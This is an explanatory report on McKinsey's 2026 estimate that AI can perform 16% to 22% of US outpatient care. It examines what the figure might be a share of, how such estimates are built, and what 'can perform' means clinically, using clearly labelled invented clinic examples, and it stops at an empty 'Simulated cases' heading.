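# McKinsey's 2026 estimate that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care

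## The report and what is known about it

In the week of 28 September 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey & Company claimed in a new report that artificial intelligence (AI) "already can perform 16% to 22% of U.S. outpatient care", according to Landi (2026). Landi's article, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, appeared in Fierce Healthcare, a health industry trade publication.

Outpatient care is care given without admitting the patient to a hospital. It includes visits to a doctor's office or clinic, procedures such as a colonoscopy when the patient goes home the same day, and telehealth appointments by video or phone. It excludes intensive care and operations that require a hospital stay, such as bowel surgery followed by three nights on a ward.

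The estimate excludes inpatient hospital care and includes work done by nurses, pharmacists, physiotherapists and front-desk staff, so it does not mean that AI can do a fifth of what doctors do. It is about existing technology and is not a forecast. The upper figure is more than a third larger than the lower one, which could reflect doubt about how good the technology is or two ways of defining the work. The claim as stated does not specify whether the percentage refers to visits, hours, dollars or tasks.

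Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said on Tuesday 29 September that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor, a claim that six physician groups disputed. In an article published on Friday 2 October, Landi wrote only that McKinsey's report came out "earlier this week", so it may have come out before or after Kennedy spoke.

### Which report it was

Searches of McKinsey's website and the press found no document containing the figure. Landi's account is therefore the only source found for the percentage, the firm's name and the week of publication. The report's title, authors, exact date, length and method are unconfirmed.

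The one plausible candidate is "The AI-powered future of care", an article listed in late November 2026 on *Insights on Healthcare*, the index page for McKinsey's writing on the subject. Its one-line summary begins "AI won't replace clinicians" and then lists expected improvements in quality and access, and changes to the workforce, payments and patient volumes. An estimate of how much outpatient care AI could handle would be useful in an article about patient volumes and payments. But the summary contains no percentage and the entry has no date, so the match is a guess based on subject matter.

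If the guess is right, McKinsey's main message was much milder than the percentage alone suggests. The two are compatible, because AI could be able to do a sixth of outpatient work without any clinician losing a job. Clinicians might check what it produces, for instance, or use the time it frees to see patients who now wait weeks for an appointment.

McKinsey published other work on healthcare in the same months that could be mistaken for the report. *The real future of work in healthcare* dates from July, which is too early, and *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond* (Patel and Singhal, 2026), the firm's annual industry outlook, came out on 11 November, which is too late. The most likely source of confusion is *KI und Digitalisierung* (McKinsey, 2026), a press release that the firm's German office published on 7 October, within days of Landi's article. It describes a study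 of AI and digital tools in German healthcare and contains the figure 22.8, which a reader could mistake for the top of the US range. The figure is McKinsey's estimate, in billions of euros a year, of what AI could contribute in Germany, partly through less bureaucracy and better steering of patients.

### McKinsey and its readers

McKinsey is a management consultancy that companies, hospitals, insurers and governments pay for advice. On its page about this work, it describes senior partner Shubham Singhal as a counselor to healthcare institutions on strategy, growth and mergers, and advertises actuarial analysis and a platform for using health data. Another senior partner, Drew Ungerman, leads the practice that covers healthcare and co-leads the McKinsey Health Institute, which publishes health research. Either the practice or the Institute could have produced the report, but the practice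 seems more likely. The Institute's entries in the firm's index deal mostly with mental health and brain health, while articles on the workforce and the business of care come from the consulting side.

Executives are the usual readers of such work, and the outlook by Patel and Singhal shows what worries them. Patel and Singhal measure the industry's health by EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). By their account, the EBITDA of providers (hospitals, clinics and physician practices) fell to $241 billion in 2022 and recovered to $350 billion in 2025, while that of insurers fell from $60 billion to $9 billion. Productivity in healthcare delivery declined by about 1% a year from 2019 to 2025, while in the wider private economy it grew by 2% a year.

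Someone reading those numbers would see an estimate of the care AI can perform as an estimate of the labor a health system might redeploy or stop paying for. A patient would instead ask whether the care would be any good.

In the same outlook, Patel and Singhal estimate that productivity gains and technology-enabled redesign could add up to 100 basis points (one percentage point) to providers' margins, assuming managers act to bring this about. This figure can't be compared directly with the 16% to 22% estimate, because converting a share of care into a change in profit margin requires knowing costs and prices. Still, the firm's outlook, published six weeks after the autumn estimate, included no projection of savings close to 16% to 22%.

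McKinsey also has a commercial stake, because it sells help with adopting technology and clients are more likely to buy that help if they believe the technology is capable. This does not make the estimate wrong. Consultancies have access to operational data that academics seldom see, and a firm that advises both hospitals and insurers would hurt itself by publishing a badly inflated number. But the estimate's reliability depends more on its method than on McKinsey's reputation, and the method is not publicly known.

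### What kind of AI

"AI" is a loose term for a claim like this, because it covers both software that looks for disease in a photograph of the retina and software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. The debate of 2026 is mostly about language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that reply in text to what a person writes or says. In outpatient care they do roughly three kinds of job.

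A patient can describe a cough to an AI model, answer questions about how long it has lasted and whether there is fever, and get an explanation or a recommendation to make an appointment. Companies have begun to build medical practices around such conversations. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *AI is coming for primary care*, reported that Oura, which makes rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced a plan in November 2026 to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. Primary care is the general, first-contact medicine of family doctors and internists, and nearly all of it is outpatient care.

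Language models also read records. A patient with diabetes and heart disease may have hundreds of pages of notes, test results and letters, and a doctor has a few minutes to find what matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a tool for office visits that uses AI to draw insights from those records. Hughes (2026) reported in August, in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to start using it.

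The AI systems also act as agents, meaning they carry out steps in other software instead of only answering questions. The examples in McKinsey's *What are AI agents, and what can they do for healthcare?* are mostly clerical: scheduling, sending documents, and verifying a patient's insurance details for a claim. McKinsey's July article, *The real future of work in healthcare*, goes a little further, describing agents that guide patients through administrative, clinical and financial steps, with human financial specialists taking over complex or sensitive cases.

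Those agent examples involve very little diagnosis or treatment. An estimate of 16% to 22% would be unsurprising, and might even be low, if McKinsey counted booking, billing and paperwork as outpatient care, but it would be a much bolder claim if McKinsey counted only clinical decisions.

### Four terms

Technical potential is the share of work that existing technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In supervised care, AI does the work and a clinician checks or approves it. In autonomous care, AI completes the clinical step and no clinician reviews the result before it takes effect. Adoption is the actual use of AI in care.

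When a patient needs a new prescription for the blood pressure tablets she has taken for years, technical potential means that a model can read her record, check that her last kidney test was normal and choose the right dose. The care is supervised if the model drafts the prescription and her doctor signs it, and autonomous if the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy. Adoption is the share of all such renewals in the country last month that went through a model.

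McKinsey's claim, in the words that Landi reported, is about technical potential, since "can perform" describes an ability. It is unclear from the wording whether a clinician is supposed to check the AI's work, which is a serious gap because the standard the AI has to meet depends on it. If a model gets 95 in 100 prescription renewals right and a doctor reliably catches the other five, a clinic could use it now, and an analyst could fairly count renewals among the tasks AI can perform. Without the doctor, five patients in every hundred would get the wrong prescription, and the same analyst would probably leave renewals out. An estimate that assumes supervision will therefore be higher than one that assumes autonomy, even for the same model.

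People in the industry often discuss two possibilities together, that AI will assist doctors and that it will replace them. Pifer Parduhn wrote that AI might let primary care doctors manage more patients or might replace them, and the subtitle of her article quotes a wearables executive on the prospect of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". A doctor who uses a model to manage more patients is still responsible for each of them and can overrule the model, whereas a "self-driving doctor" would presumably have no human doctor overseeing it.

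Adoption is easier to measure than potential, but the available figures are crude. McKinsey surveyed health organizations on their use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, including language models. The share that had implemented it rose from 25% in late 2023 to 47% in 2024 and 50% by the end of 2025, according to Open Minds' *50% Of Health Care Organizations Have Implemented Generative AI Tools*. According to the same summary, more than 80% of respondents reported at least one use of generative AI already deployed to end users. The two results are hard to reconcile unless "implemented" meant more than having one tool in use, and they show how much an adoption rate depends on the wording of the question.

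Both percentages count organizations. A hospital group that uses a language model only to draft letters to insurers could count fully as an adopter, even though it uses no AI in clinical decisions. The survey's 50% is the share of organizations that have adopted AI, while the autumn report's 16% to 22% is the share of outpatient care that AI could perform. Together, the figures are not evidence that health systems already use more AI than the technology can support.

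The German study shows the difference between use and potential more clearly because it measures both in euros per year. McKinsey estimates that digital applications already bring German healthcare €11.5 billion a year in benefits, and that AI and further digitalization could together add another €80 billion a year. For US outpatient care, the press has reported only a figure for potential.

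## What the percentage is a share of

McKinsey has not published the total that its 16% to 22% is a share of, or its definition of outpatient care. Analysts can't count care directly, so they count visits, clinicians' hours, dollars, or single tasks such as reading a blood test or writing a note. AI's share of a clinic's work can be nearly twice as large by one of these measures as by another.

The wording of the claim offers only weak clues. "Perform" fits tasks and procedures better than spending, which counts a little against dollars, but McKinsey often measures healthcare in money. Its German study gave AI's potential in euros, and Patel and Singhal based their outlook on an annually updated model of what each part of the healthcare industry earns. "Perform" may also be Landi's word rather than McKinsey's.

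### Where outpatient care begins and ends

Outpatient care ordinarily means any care without a hospital admission. That includes six hours in an emergency department if the patient then goes home, as well as a tooth filling, a flu shot at a pharmacy and four hours of dialysis. An analyst might reasonably leave some of these out, and each omission changes the percentage. Counting dentistry would lower AI's share because a language model can't fill a tooth, while counting every message that patients send to a doctor's office would probably raise it.

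McKinsey's other work doesn't settle what the firm counts as outpatient care. Patel and Singhal divide providers into hospitals, post-acute care (such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay), office-based physicians, "pre- or nonacute" care, diagnostics, virtual care and other professionals. None of these segments corresponds to outpatient care. The hospital segment presumably includes both clinics and wards, so an analyst using these segments would have to split the hospital figures or leave out a good deal of specialist care.

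The percentage could also be a share of primary care alone. A technical appendix from the McKinsey Health Institute describes a model of current and future primary care, built for an interactive feature produced with the West Health Institute. Nothing found so far connects that model to the 16% to 22% estimate. If McKinsey did use something like it, the estimate would cover family doctors but not cardiology clinics or day-surgery centers, and the same percentage would represent much less care.

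The boundary of outpatient care also moves from year to year. Patel and Singhal project that the earnings of ambulatory surgery centers, where patients have an operation and go home the same day, will grow 6.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, or about 38% in total. They project 3.7% a year for hospitals, or about 20% in total. Earnings are only a rough guide to the number of operations, but if surgery keeps moving out of hospitals, outpatient care will include more work that surgeons must do by hand. The share of outpatient care that AI can perform could then fall even as the technology improves.

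### Four things to count

Most people would probably read the figure as a share of visits, meaning that AI could handle 16 to 22 of every 100 appointments. Taken strictly, this would require AI to manage each of those visits from the patient's first complaint to the treatment plan. A share of visits also counts a sore throat the same as a first appointment after a cancer diagnosis, and it leaves out the work clinicians do between appointments, such as checking lab results, answering messages and renewing prescriptions.

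If the percentage is a share of clinicians' hours, AI could do the work that now fills 16% to 22% of their time. The analyst has to decide who counts as a clinician, since nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists all spend hours on outpatient care, and whether to subtract the time people spend checking the AI. If a model does six minutes of a doctor's typing and she spends two minutes reading the result, it frees only four minutes of her time.

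Measuring care by spending weights each piece of care by its price, so expensive treatment has a large influence. Most of the bill for a cancer drug infusion, for example, may be for the drug itself, which AI can't replace. A share of spending is also easy to mistake for a saving. If AI handles an $80 visit and the clinic still charges $80, AI has performed $80 of care without saving money for anyone except perhaps the clinic.

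An analyst could also count only the cost of labor, which would weight each hour by pay, so a surgeon's hour would count for more than a nurse's. That would exclude drug prices, but the share of labor cost would still not equal the savings in wages if clinicians supervise the AI. *The next medical provider*, an essay from the venture capital firm Primary, predicts that a physician will manage several AI agents at once and remain accountable for what they do, and a clinic would still have to pay her for that.

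Counting tasks probably gives the highest estimate of how much care AI can perform. According to the *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report*, by the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society, AI performs at a specialist level on narrow, well-defined tasks. It does best at retrieving, classifying or summarizing information and is less reliable on tasks that require clinical judgment under uncertainty. Most visits include both kinds of task, so a model could do a fair number of the tasks in nearly every visit but handle few visits entirely on its own.

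A task count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. Suppose a visit consists of five tasks: reading the record, questioning the patient, examining her, deciding on treatment and writing the note. If AI can do only the note, its share is one in five, or 20%. If another analyst splits the note into a summary, billing codes and patient instructions, AI can do three of seven tasks, or 43%, although neither the technology nor the visit has changed.

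### An example with 1,000 visits

An invented clinic shows how far the counts can diverge. It has 1,000 visits of three kinds.

| Kind of visit | Visits | Minutes each | Price each | Total minutes | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 600 | 10 | $80 | 6,000 | $48,000 |
| Moderate | 300 | 20 | $160 | 6,000 | $48,000 |
| Complex | 100 | 40 | $500 | 4,000 | $50,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 16,000 | $146,000 |

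Suppose AI handles 200 of the simple visits from start to finish. Those are 20% of all visits, but they took only 2,000 of the clinicians' 16,000 minutes (12.5%) and brought in $16,000 of the clinic's $146,000 (about 11%). A press release could accurately use any of these three percentages.

The order of these percentages depends on which visits AI handles. If it handled 50 complex visits and no simple ones, it would account for 5% of visits, 17% of spending and, as before, 12.5% of clinicians' time. But AI seems more likely to start with simple visits, so the share of visits will usually be the largest.

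The next table shows how many simple visits AI would have to handle in this clinic for its share to reach 16% or 22%, the two ends of McKinsey's range.

| What the percentage is a share of | Simple visits needed for 16% | Simple visits needed for 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 160 | 220 |
| Clinicians' time | 256 | 352 |
| Spending | 292 | 402 |

The clinic has 600 simple visits, so a reader who knows the range but not the denominator can't tell whether AI can handle about a quarter of them or two-thirds, a much wider gap than the one between 16% and 22%.

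Now suppose AI does a fifth of the tasks within every visit instead of handling some visits from start to finish. All 1,000 patients still see a clinician. If the tasks AI does take an average amount of time, it frees 3,200 minutes, a fifth of the total, and the clinic could see 1,250 patients in the hours it used to need for 1,000. In practice it might not manage that many, because AI saves only two minutes on a simple visit and eight on a complex one, and the clinic can use that time to see more patients only if it can shorten its appointments.

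AI can perform 20% of outpatient care in both clinics. In the clinic where AI handles whole visits, 200 patients never see a clinician and the other 800 notice no change. In the clinic where it handles parts of visits, every patient still sees a clinician, who has help from AI.

Companies are pursuing both arrangements. The Epic tool that Hughes described takes over part of a visit by pulling information from the record, while a clinician still conducts the visit. An AI-based primary care company such as Counsel Health could in principle take over whole visits. Having AI do parts of visits would let doctors manage more patients, which is the milder of the two futures that Pifer Parduhn reported. To replace doctors, AI would have to handle whole visits, including many that are not simple.

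### Clinical and administrative work

The invented clinic so far has only clinicians, but a real one also has staff who book appointments, check insurance and send bills. Suppose they spend 8,000 minutes on the same 1,000 visits, bringing the total to 24,000 minutes. AI could then reach 16% of all the work, the low end of McKinsey's range, by doing 48% of the clerical part. It could reach the high end, 22%, by doing 66% of the clerical part, still without diagnosing or treating anyone.

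That possibility deserves weight because health organizations have had their early successes with AI in clerical work. McKinsey's *AI tensions in healthcare* (2026) reports that gains so far are mostly in administrative and operational work, where the risks are lower and the effects clearer, and calls clinical applications the next frontier. McKinsey's July article on the healthcare workforce also describes organizations starting with back-office functions, and cites productivity gains of up to 40% in billing operations. A 40% gain frees at most 29% of staff hours, rather than 40%, because staff who process 40% more bills per hour can finish the old number in 71% of the time.

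If McKinsey counted dollars, its estimate would be hard to explain by administrative work alone. A 2023 paper by Zemmel and Cutler on AI and healthcare productivity cited an estimate that administration makes up nearly 25% of all US healthcare spending. At that share, AI would have to do about 64% of all administrative work to reach 16% of spending, and 88% to reach 22%.

Generation Investment Management's *How AI could change healthcare delivery in the US* implies a lower share. It puts annual spending on administration at close to $1 trillion, out of about $5.3 trillion in total health spending in 2024, or about 19%. At that share, AI could do all of the administration and still fall short of 22%. These shares cover the whole health system, including insurers' offices, so the share for outpatient clinics may differ. But they suggest that an estimate in dollars would have to include at least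 some clinical care, while an estimate in staff hours might include none, since an hour of a billing clerk's time costs much less than an hour of a doctor's.

The line between clinical work and paperwork is blurry. A doctor's visit note is both a record that the next doctor will rely on and evidence that an insurer wants before it pays. Analysts would disagree about which category it belongs in. Because language models do writing most readily, that choice could shift a large block of work from one category to the other.

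### National totals

No official statistic matches outpatient care exactly, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Americans made about 1.0 billion visits to office-based physicians in 2019, or a little over three per person. As an illustration, 16% of those visits is 160 million a year and 22% is 220 million. The true outpatient total is larger because the survey left out emergency departments and hospital clinics. The survey also predates the spread of telehealth during the pandemic.

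For spending, the nearest official category is "physician and clinical services" in the national accounts kept by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main public insurance programs. Spending in this category was $978 billion in 2023. As an illustration, 16% of that would be about $156 billion and 22% about $215 billion. The category doesn't match outpatient care exactly, because it includes fees that doctors bill separately for treating hospital inpatients and excludes what hospitals charge for care in their own outpatient departments.

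These conversions can't be combined to say that AI could handle 160 million visits worth $156 billion. If all the visits were simple ones at the invented clinic's price of $80, 160 million would be worth about $13 billion and 220 million about $18 billion. If McKinsey meant a share of visits, an investor or health minister who read the estimate as a share of spending could be wrong by a factor of ten.

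### How the meaning shifts in retelling

The rewordings below are invented, because there is no other article to compare with Landi's. Each would be an easy mistake to make, partly because "outpatient care" is an awkward phrase that a headline writer would want to replace.

The estimate excludes inpatient care and includes clerical work, so "AI can do a fifth of medical work" is an inaccurate paraphrase. In the invented clinic, a system that did half the clerical work and nothing else would perform about 17% of outpatient care without doing anything most people would call medical work.

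Replacing "outpatient care" with "healthcare" changes the dollar amount the most. The $5.3 trillion that the United States spent on healthcare in 2024 includes hospital stays, nursing homes, prescription drugs and insurers' administrative costs. A 16% to 22% share of that would be roughly $850 billion to $1.2 trillion, more than five times the amount in the illustration based on physician and clinical services. Readers couldn't notice the substitution because the percentage stays the same.

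Dropping the word "can" also changes the claim. "AI already performs 16% to 22% of outpatient care" is a claim about adoption, which would need different evidence.

"AI can do a fifth of doctors' jobs" is the furthest from the original. It leaves out everyone in outpatient care who is not a doctor, and it could mean either a fifth of the work in each job or all the work in a fifth of the jobs. If AI can do a fifth of each doctor's work in a ten-doctor practice, the owners might employ eight doctors and keep the number of patients the same, keep all ten and see 25% more patients, or let the ten go home on time. AI's share of the work is 20% in every case, but the practice could lose anywhere from zero to two jobs.

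## How estimates of this kind are made

McKinsey's method for the 16% to 22% estimate is not public. To check the figure, a reader would need to know what data the analysts used, whether they scored tasks, visits or something else, who judged what AI could do, how well it had to perform to count, and why the estimate is a range. Landi's summary of the claim includes none of this information.

McKinsey has explained how it made two related estimates. In a 2025 study, it estimated how many hours of all American work machines could take over, and in a 2023 paper, it estimated how much money AI could save in healthcare. No evidence was found that the 2026 report used either method, so both are included only for comparison.

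### Scoring the whole economy

Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues estimated in *Agents, robots, and us* that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, published the study in November 2025.

They first broke about 800 occupations into about 2,000 activities, using databases from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and O*NET, a Department of Labor program that describes what people do at work. In a clinic, taking a patient's history might be one activity and giving an injection another.

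They then worked out which cognitive, social and emotional, or physical capabilities each activity requires, such as logical reasoning or fine motor skills. For each activity, they compared the level of human skill required with what technology can do, including technology demonstrated only in a lab. The 57% is the share of hours people now spend on activities, or parts of activities, that the technology could handle.

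The team judged each activity by how people do it today, which could make the estimate too low in places. For example, a nurse needs some dexterity to wrap a blood pressure cuff around a patient's arm, but a home monitor can send in the same reading without a robot.

The study assigns 44 of the 57 percentage points to "agents" and 13 to "robots", using both words more broadly than usual. An agent is any technology that automates nonphysical work, whether or not it uses AI, so the 44 points are not strictly a figure for AI. A plain online booking form, for example, would presumably count.

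Nonphysical work makes up 65% of all work hours, and agents could do about two-thirds of it. Physical work makes up the other 35%, and robots could do a little over a third of it. Much of the nonphysical work that agents couldn't do depends on social and emotional skills, such as a teacher's ability to see from a student's face that he is confused.

The study's 57% figure comes from what the team calls the late scenario of expert estimates, and the early scenario gives 65%. Presumably the experts disagreed about how soon technology will reach a given level of skill, and the late scenario uses the more cautious answers. McKinsey's outpatient range might have a similar origin, but it is proportionally wider. Its upper end is 38% above its lower end, compared with 14% in the study of all work.

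Yee and colleagues counted only paid work, which leaves out a good deal of healthcare, such as a daughter sorting her father's pills. They also wrote that their 57% figure is "not a forecast of job losses" and that adoption may take decades. Their example is radiology, where employment grew by about 3% a year from 2017 to 2024 while AI got better at reading scans.

McKinsey calculated the dollar value separately. It estimated how many hours employers would actually automate by 2030 in a midpoint scenario, multiplied those hours by wages, and got about $2.9 trillion a year. Applying the 57% directly to the national wage bill would leave out this estimate of adoption.

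The activity method is older than this study. McKinsey (2024) used O*NET's detailed work activities in a set of slides on automation and sorted work into types such as managing people, processing data and physical work in unpredictable settings. *Agents, robots, and us*, a companion report by the McKinsey Global Institute on ten European countries, also uses O*NET, so it describes European jobs partly with data on American ones.

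This method would fit outpatient care poorly because the databases sort work mainly by occupation. A registered nurse on a surgical ward does very different work from one in a diabetes clinic, but they have the same job title. An analyst could find out how many nurses work in doctors' offices, but would still have to estimate how those nurses spend their time.

### The formula

Estimates of this kind come down to a weighted sum:

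share AI can do = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each weight w is one activity's share of the total, and the weights add up to 100%. Each feasible fraction f is the part of that activity that AI can do. The study of all work fits this form with only two activities. Nonphysical work (65% of hours, 68% feasible) and physical work (35% of hours, 37% feasible) together give 57%. The weights could also be shares of visits or spending, depending on the denominator.

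The next table applies the formula to an invented clinic. Two experts score the same three activities and disagree about only one of them.

| Activity | Share of hours | Feasible, first expert | Adds to total | Feasible, second expert | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, messages and billing | 40% | 30% | 12.0 points | 30% | 12.0 points |
| History, diagnosis and treatment decisions | 35% | 12% | 4.2 points | 28% | 9.8 points |
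| Physical examinations and procedures | 25% | 0% | 0 points | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 16.2% | | 21.8% |

The totals almost exactly match the two ends of McKinsey's range. The first expert thinks AI can do about an eighth of the diagnostic work, and the second thinks it can do more than a quarter. That disagreement alone changes the total by 5.6 points (16 points times a weight of 35%). Two sensible doctors could easily differ by that much.

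The estimate also depends on the weights. If examinations and procedures took 35% of the hours and paperwork only 30%, the first expert's scores would give 13.2% instead of 16.2%, with no change in what AI can do.

Very different scores can also produce the same total. In its July article on the healthcare workforce, McKinsey wrote that organizations can now automate up to 50% of administrative work. Automating 50% of the administrative work in this clinic would by itself account for 20% of all hours.

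Some analysts score each activity as a plain yes or no, so their totals depend heavily on the threshold for a yes. For example, if checking routine lab results takes 6% of a clinic's hours and a model handles 97% of those results correctly, the activity adds 6 percentage points to the total when the analyst requires 95% accuracy and nothing when the analyst requires 99%. That difference is as large as the gap between the low and high ends of McKinsey's estimate, 16% and 22%.

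A weighted sum also ignores how activities depend on each other. Suppose a visit has five steps, AI does each one correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. Counting steps would put AI's share at 90%, but AI would get all five steps right in only 59% of visits (0.9⁵).

The formula has no term for whether a tool fits the rest of the clinic's work, which is a practical problem as well as a mathematical one. AMA and DiMe found that in successful uses of AI in medicine, the task was clearly bounded, the tool fitted the way clinicians already worked, and someone had checked its performance under real-world conditions.

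The sum can also come out too low, because AI may make some activities unnecessary. If AI immediately answers a patient's question about her medication, nobody has to call her back, leave a message and call again the next day. An analyst who scores whether AI can make those calls might miss that most of them are no longer needed.

### Counting savings instead

*The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (Sahni, Stein and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much money AI could save, not how much care it can perform. The estimate is 5% to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. Three of the four authors worked at McKinsey, and the fourth, David Cutler, is an economist at Harvard.

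The paper is now mainly of historical interest. It assumed the technology available at the time and named generative AI as one of the newer approaches that would increase the savings. But it documents how people at McKinsey built an AI estimate specifically for healthcare without scoring activities.

They used McKinsey's data to calculate the costs of hospitals, physician groups and private insurers by subtracting operating profit from revenue. They divided these costs into administration and medical care, and for hospitals and physician groups split medical care into labor and everything else. Then they listed areas where AI might help, such as scheduling operating rooms or processing claims, and gave each a percentage saving. Finally, they deducted the cost of running the AI and multiplied the result by the relevant costs.

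The paper's worked example is quality and safety in hospitals, which includes predicting which patients are about to get worse. Hospitals took in $1,192 billion in 2019 and kept $96 billion as operating profit, which left $1,096 billion in costs, including $508 billion for medical labor. The paper estimates net savings in this area at 2% to 4%, or $15 billion to $25 billion a year. Since 2% to 4% of $508 billion is only about $10 billion to $20 billion, the published range probably includes some savings outside labor or was rounded up.

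The crucial input is the percentage saving, which the authors based on their experience with healthcare organizations. They acknowledged that they had few experimental studies to draw on and that their evidence was in places "less analytically rigorous than traditional economics papers".

Other parts of the total are scaled from results for other groups. For public insurers, the authors started with their result for private insurers and assumed 45% of the costs and three-quarters of the savings opportunity. They treated dentists, home health agencies and other sites of care in a similar way, starting with physician groups and halving the opportunity. These two estimates make up $40 billion to $70 billion of the total.

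The low end of the total range is the sum of the low figures for all five groups, and the high end is the sum of the high figures. The total would fall at either end only if all five groups came in at that end together. A range built this way is not a confidence interval, and nobody can say how likely the true figure is to fall within it. The same may be true of McKinsey's range of 16% to 22%.

In estimating the savings, McKinsey also assumes that every organization that could use the technology does so at full scale. The estimate excludes the one-time cost of building the systems, which McKinsey puts at 1.0 to 1.5 times the annual savings. Nationally, that cost would be between $200 billion and $540 billion.

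Physician groups are the part of the paper closest to outpatient care. Sahni and colleagues estimated that AI could save these groups $20 billion to $60 billion a year, or about 3% to 8% of their costs. Half of the savings would come from administration. For example, software can predict which patients will miss an appointment, so that staff can call them or arrange transportation. This saves money, but the software doesn't perform care in the usual sense. When AI does perform care, it may save nothing, for example if the clinic's price stays the same. The 3% to 8% estimate therefore isn't evidence for or against McKinsey's estimate of 16% to 22%.

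The paper was clearer about supervision than McKinsey's 2026 claim is, at least as worded in the press. It used the scale for self-driving cars, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). It rated clinical decisions at about level 1, with AI suggesting treatments while the clinician and patient decide. It rated reading scans at level 2, with a human making the final decision, and processing insurance claims at level 4.

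### Clues about the 2026 estimate

McKinsey has already applied the categories of its 2025 study to healthcare. In its July article, it charted the roles of people, agents and robots in the healthcare delivery workforce and concluded that AI can take over very few jobs from end to end. The firm therefore seems to have been analyzing healthcare work by activity a few months before it published the 16% to 22% estimate. It is reasonable to guess that it made the estimate by counting activities, but this is only a guess.

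One reason to doubt the estimate is that 16% to 22% of outpatient care looks low if agents can do 44% of all American work. The 44% also describes the technology of 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

Outpatient care involves more hands-on work than an average office job. Yee and colleagues list registered nurses among the "people-centric" occupations, in which about half the hours go to physical activity that current technology can't replicate. They put receptionists and medical assistants in a mixed group, where people, agents and robots would each do a substantial part of the work. They also expect skills in assisting and caring to change least, while McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age* lists invoicing among the skills most exposed to automation.

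Physical work alone probably can't account for the gap, though. Across the economy, agents could do about two-thirds of nonphysical work. At that rate, a share of 16% to 22% would mean that only a quarter to a third of outpatient work is nonphysical, which is implausibly low for a setting with so much conversation, record-keeping, messaging and billing. Outpatient work may call for more social and emotional skill than other desk work. McKinsey may also have set a stricter standard than the 2025 study did, for instance by excluding technology that works only in a lab. Or it may have left out administrative work or counted only whole visits.

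The opening of McKinsey's November outlook, where Patel and Singhal set out their main numbers, does not include the figure, though it would have been a natural place to repeat it. Those numbers come from the firm's model of industry earnings. The 2023 paper also took its profit figures from McKinsey's earnings data, so the 16% to 22% could have come from a model of dollars instead of a count of hours.

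### Objections and replies

The easiest criticism of these numbers is that they are opinions. Someone has to judge that AI can do 12% of diagnostic work, or that hospitals can save 2% to 4% on safety, and outsiders can't repeat that judgment as they could an experiment. McKinsey often cites its own experience as the source. In the July article, it does so for labor savings of more than 20% from redesigned care, and for its view that organizations need improvements of 40% to 50% across whole processes.

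Defenders can fairly answer that nobody has a better way to assess so many activities. Testing AI on all 2,000 would take years, and the tested models would be obsolete by the end. Averaging many judgments also helps, because random errors tend to cancel. If 2,000 equally weighted scores had independent errors of typically 20 points, their average would be off by only about half a point.

That defense fails if the judges share a bias. If every judge is 5 points too optimistic, the average is 5 points too high, however many activities they score. People who choose to work on AI may well share some optimism, and longtime clinicians may share some pessimism. An estimate would be more convincing if both groups had scored the same list and the analysts had published the scores. Yee and colleagues did at least publish a technical appendix, as did the McKinsey Health Institute for its primary care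 model.

These calculations leave out what happens to patients, which is a more serious objection for medicine. The 2025 study assesses whether technology reaches the skill level a task requires, and a system can reach that level in a lab without anyone knowing whether patients would be better or worse off. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, reviewed the research on AI agents in medicine and found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks. Prospective studies, which follow the use of a system in routine practice from the start, were relatively rare.

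The lack of outcome studies matters more for diagnosis than for paperwork. If AI puts the wrong code on a bill, the insurer rejects the claim and a clerk fixes it, so a clinic can learn most of what it needs to know from a test on old bills. If AI wrongly tells a patient that her headache needs no scan, the mistake may not surface for months, and a test on stored cases could easily miss it. McKinsey's estimate could be made up mostly of either kind of task, so the lack of outcome studies could be a minor weakness or a major one.

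The estimate covers what AI is able to do, not whether patients benefit, but in medicine it is hard to say that a system can perform a task without some idea of how the patients do afterwards. The missing studies are not evidence that AI performs badly. A review published in November 2026 largely covers research on models that have since been replaced, and the newer ones could be good enough for tasks that the older ones failed.

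McKinsey also has a commercial interest, since it sells help with AI and does best if clients believe that the potential is large and that they can't reach it alone. In its July article, McKinsey tells executives that American care organizations spend more than $150 billion a year on information technology and still have lower labor productivity than two decades ago. It says that adding AI to old ways of working will not help, that these organizations need a "bold redesign" of the whole operation, and that those that fall behind may never catch up.

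The McKinsey Global Institute says that McKinsey's partners pay for all of its work and that no outside business or government commissions it. This rules out a paying client who wants a particular answer, but the firm still has its own interest because the partners also profit from its consulting. The institute may not have produced the 2026 report, so it is unclear whether the statement applies to it.

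McKinsey doesn't appear to always choose the largest number. Yee and colleagues led with 57%, although their early scenario gave 65%. According to the July article, removing 20% of a job's tasks rarely removes 20% of its cost, because the employee usually moves on to other work and the organization also has to pay for the technology. An estimate like 16% to 22% therefore can't be read directly as savings. This is good advice for executives, though it also gives them a reason to hire a consulting firm like McKinsey.

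## What "can perform" means and what clinical studies show

Suppose a woman books an urgent appointment because it has hurt to urinate for two days. Saying that an AI model can "perform" her care could mean four things. It could reach the right diagnosis when researchers use her case as a test and compare its answer with doctors' answers. It could question her safely while a doctor watches and stays in charge of her treatment. It could diagnose a bladder infection and send a prescription to the pharmacy with nobody checking. Or it could do all this and leave her as healthy a month later as a doctor would have.

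McKinsey's claim, as Landi reported it, could have any of these meanings, each harder to prove than the one before. A test on written cases puts nobody at risk, while proving that patients do equally well takes large trials and months of follow-up.

### Simulated cases

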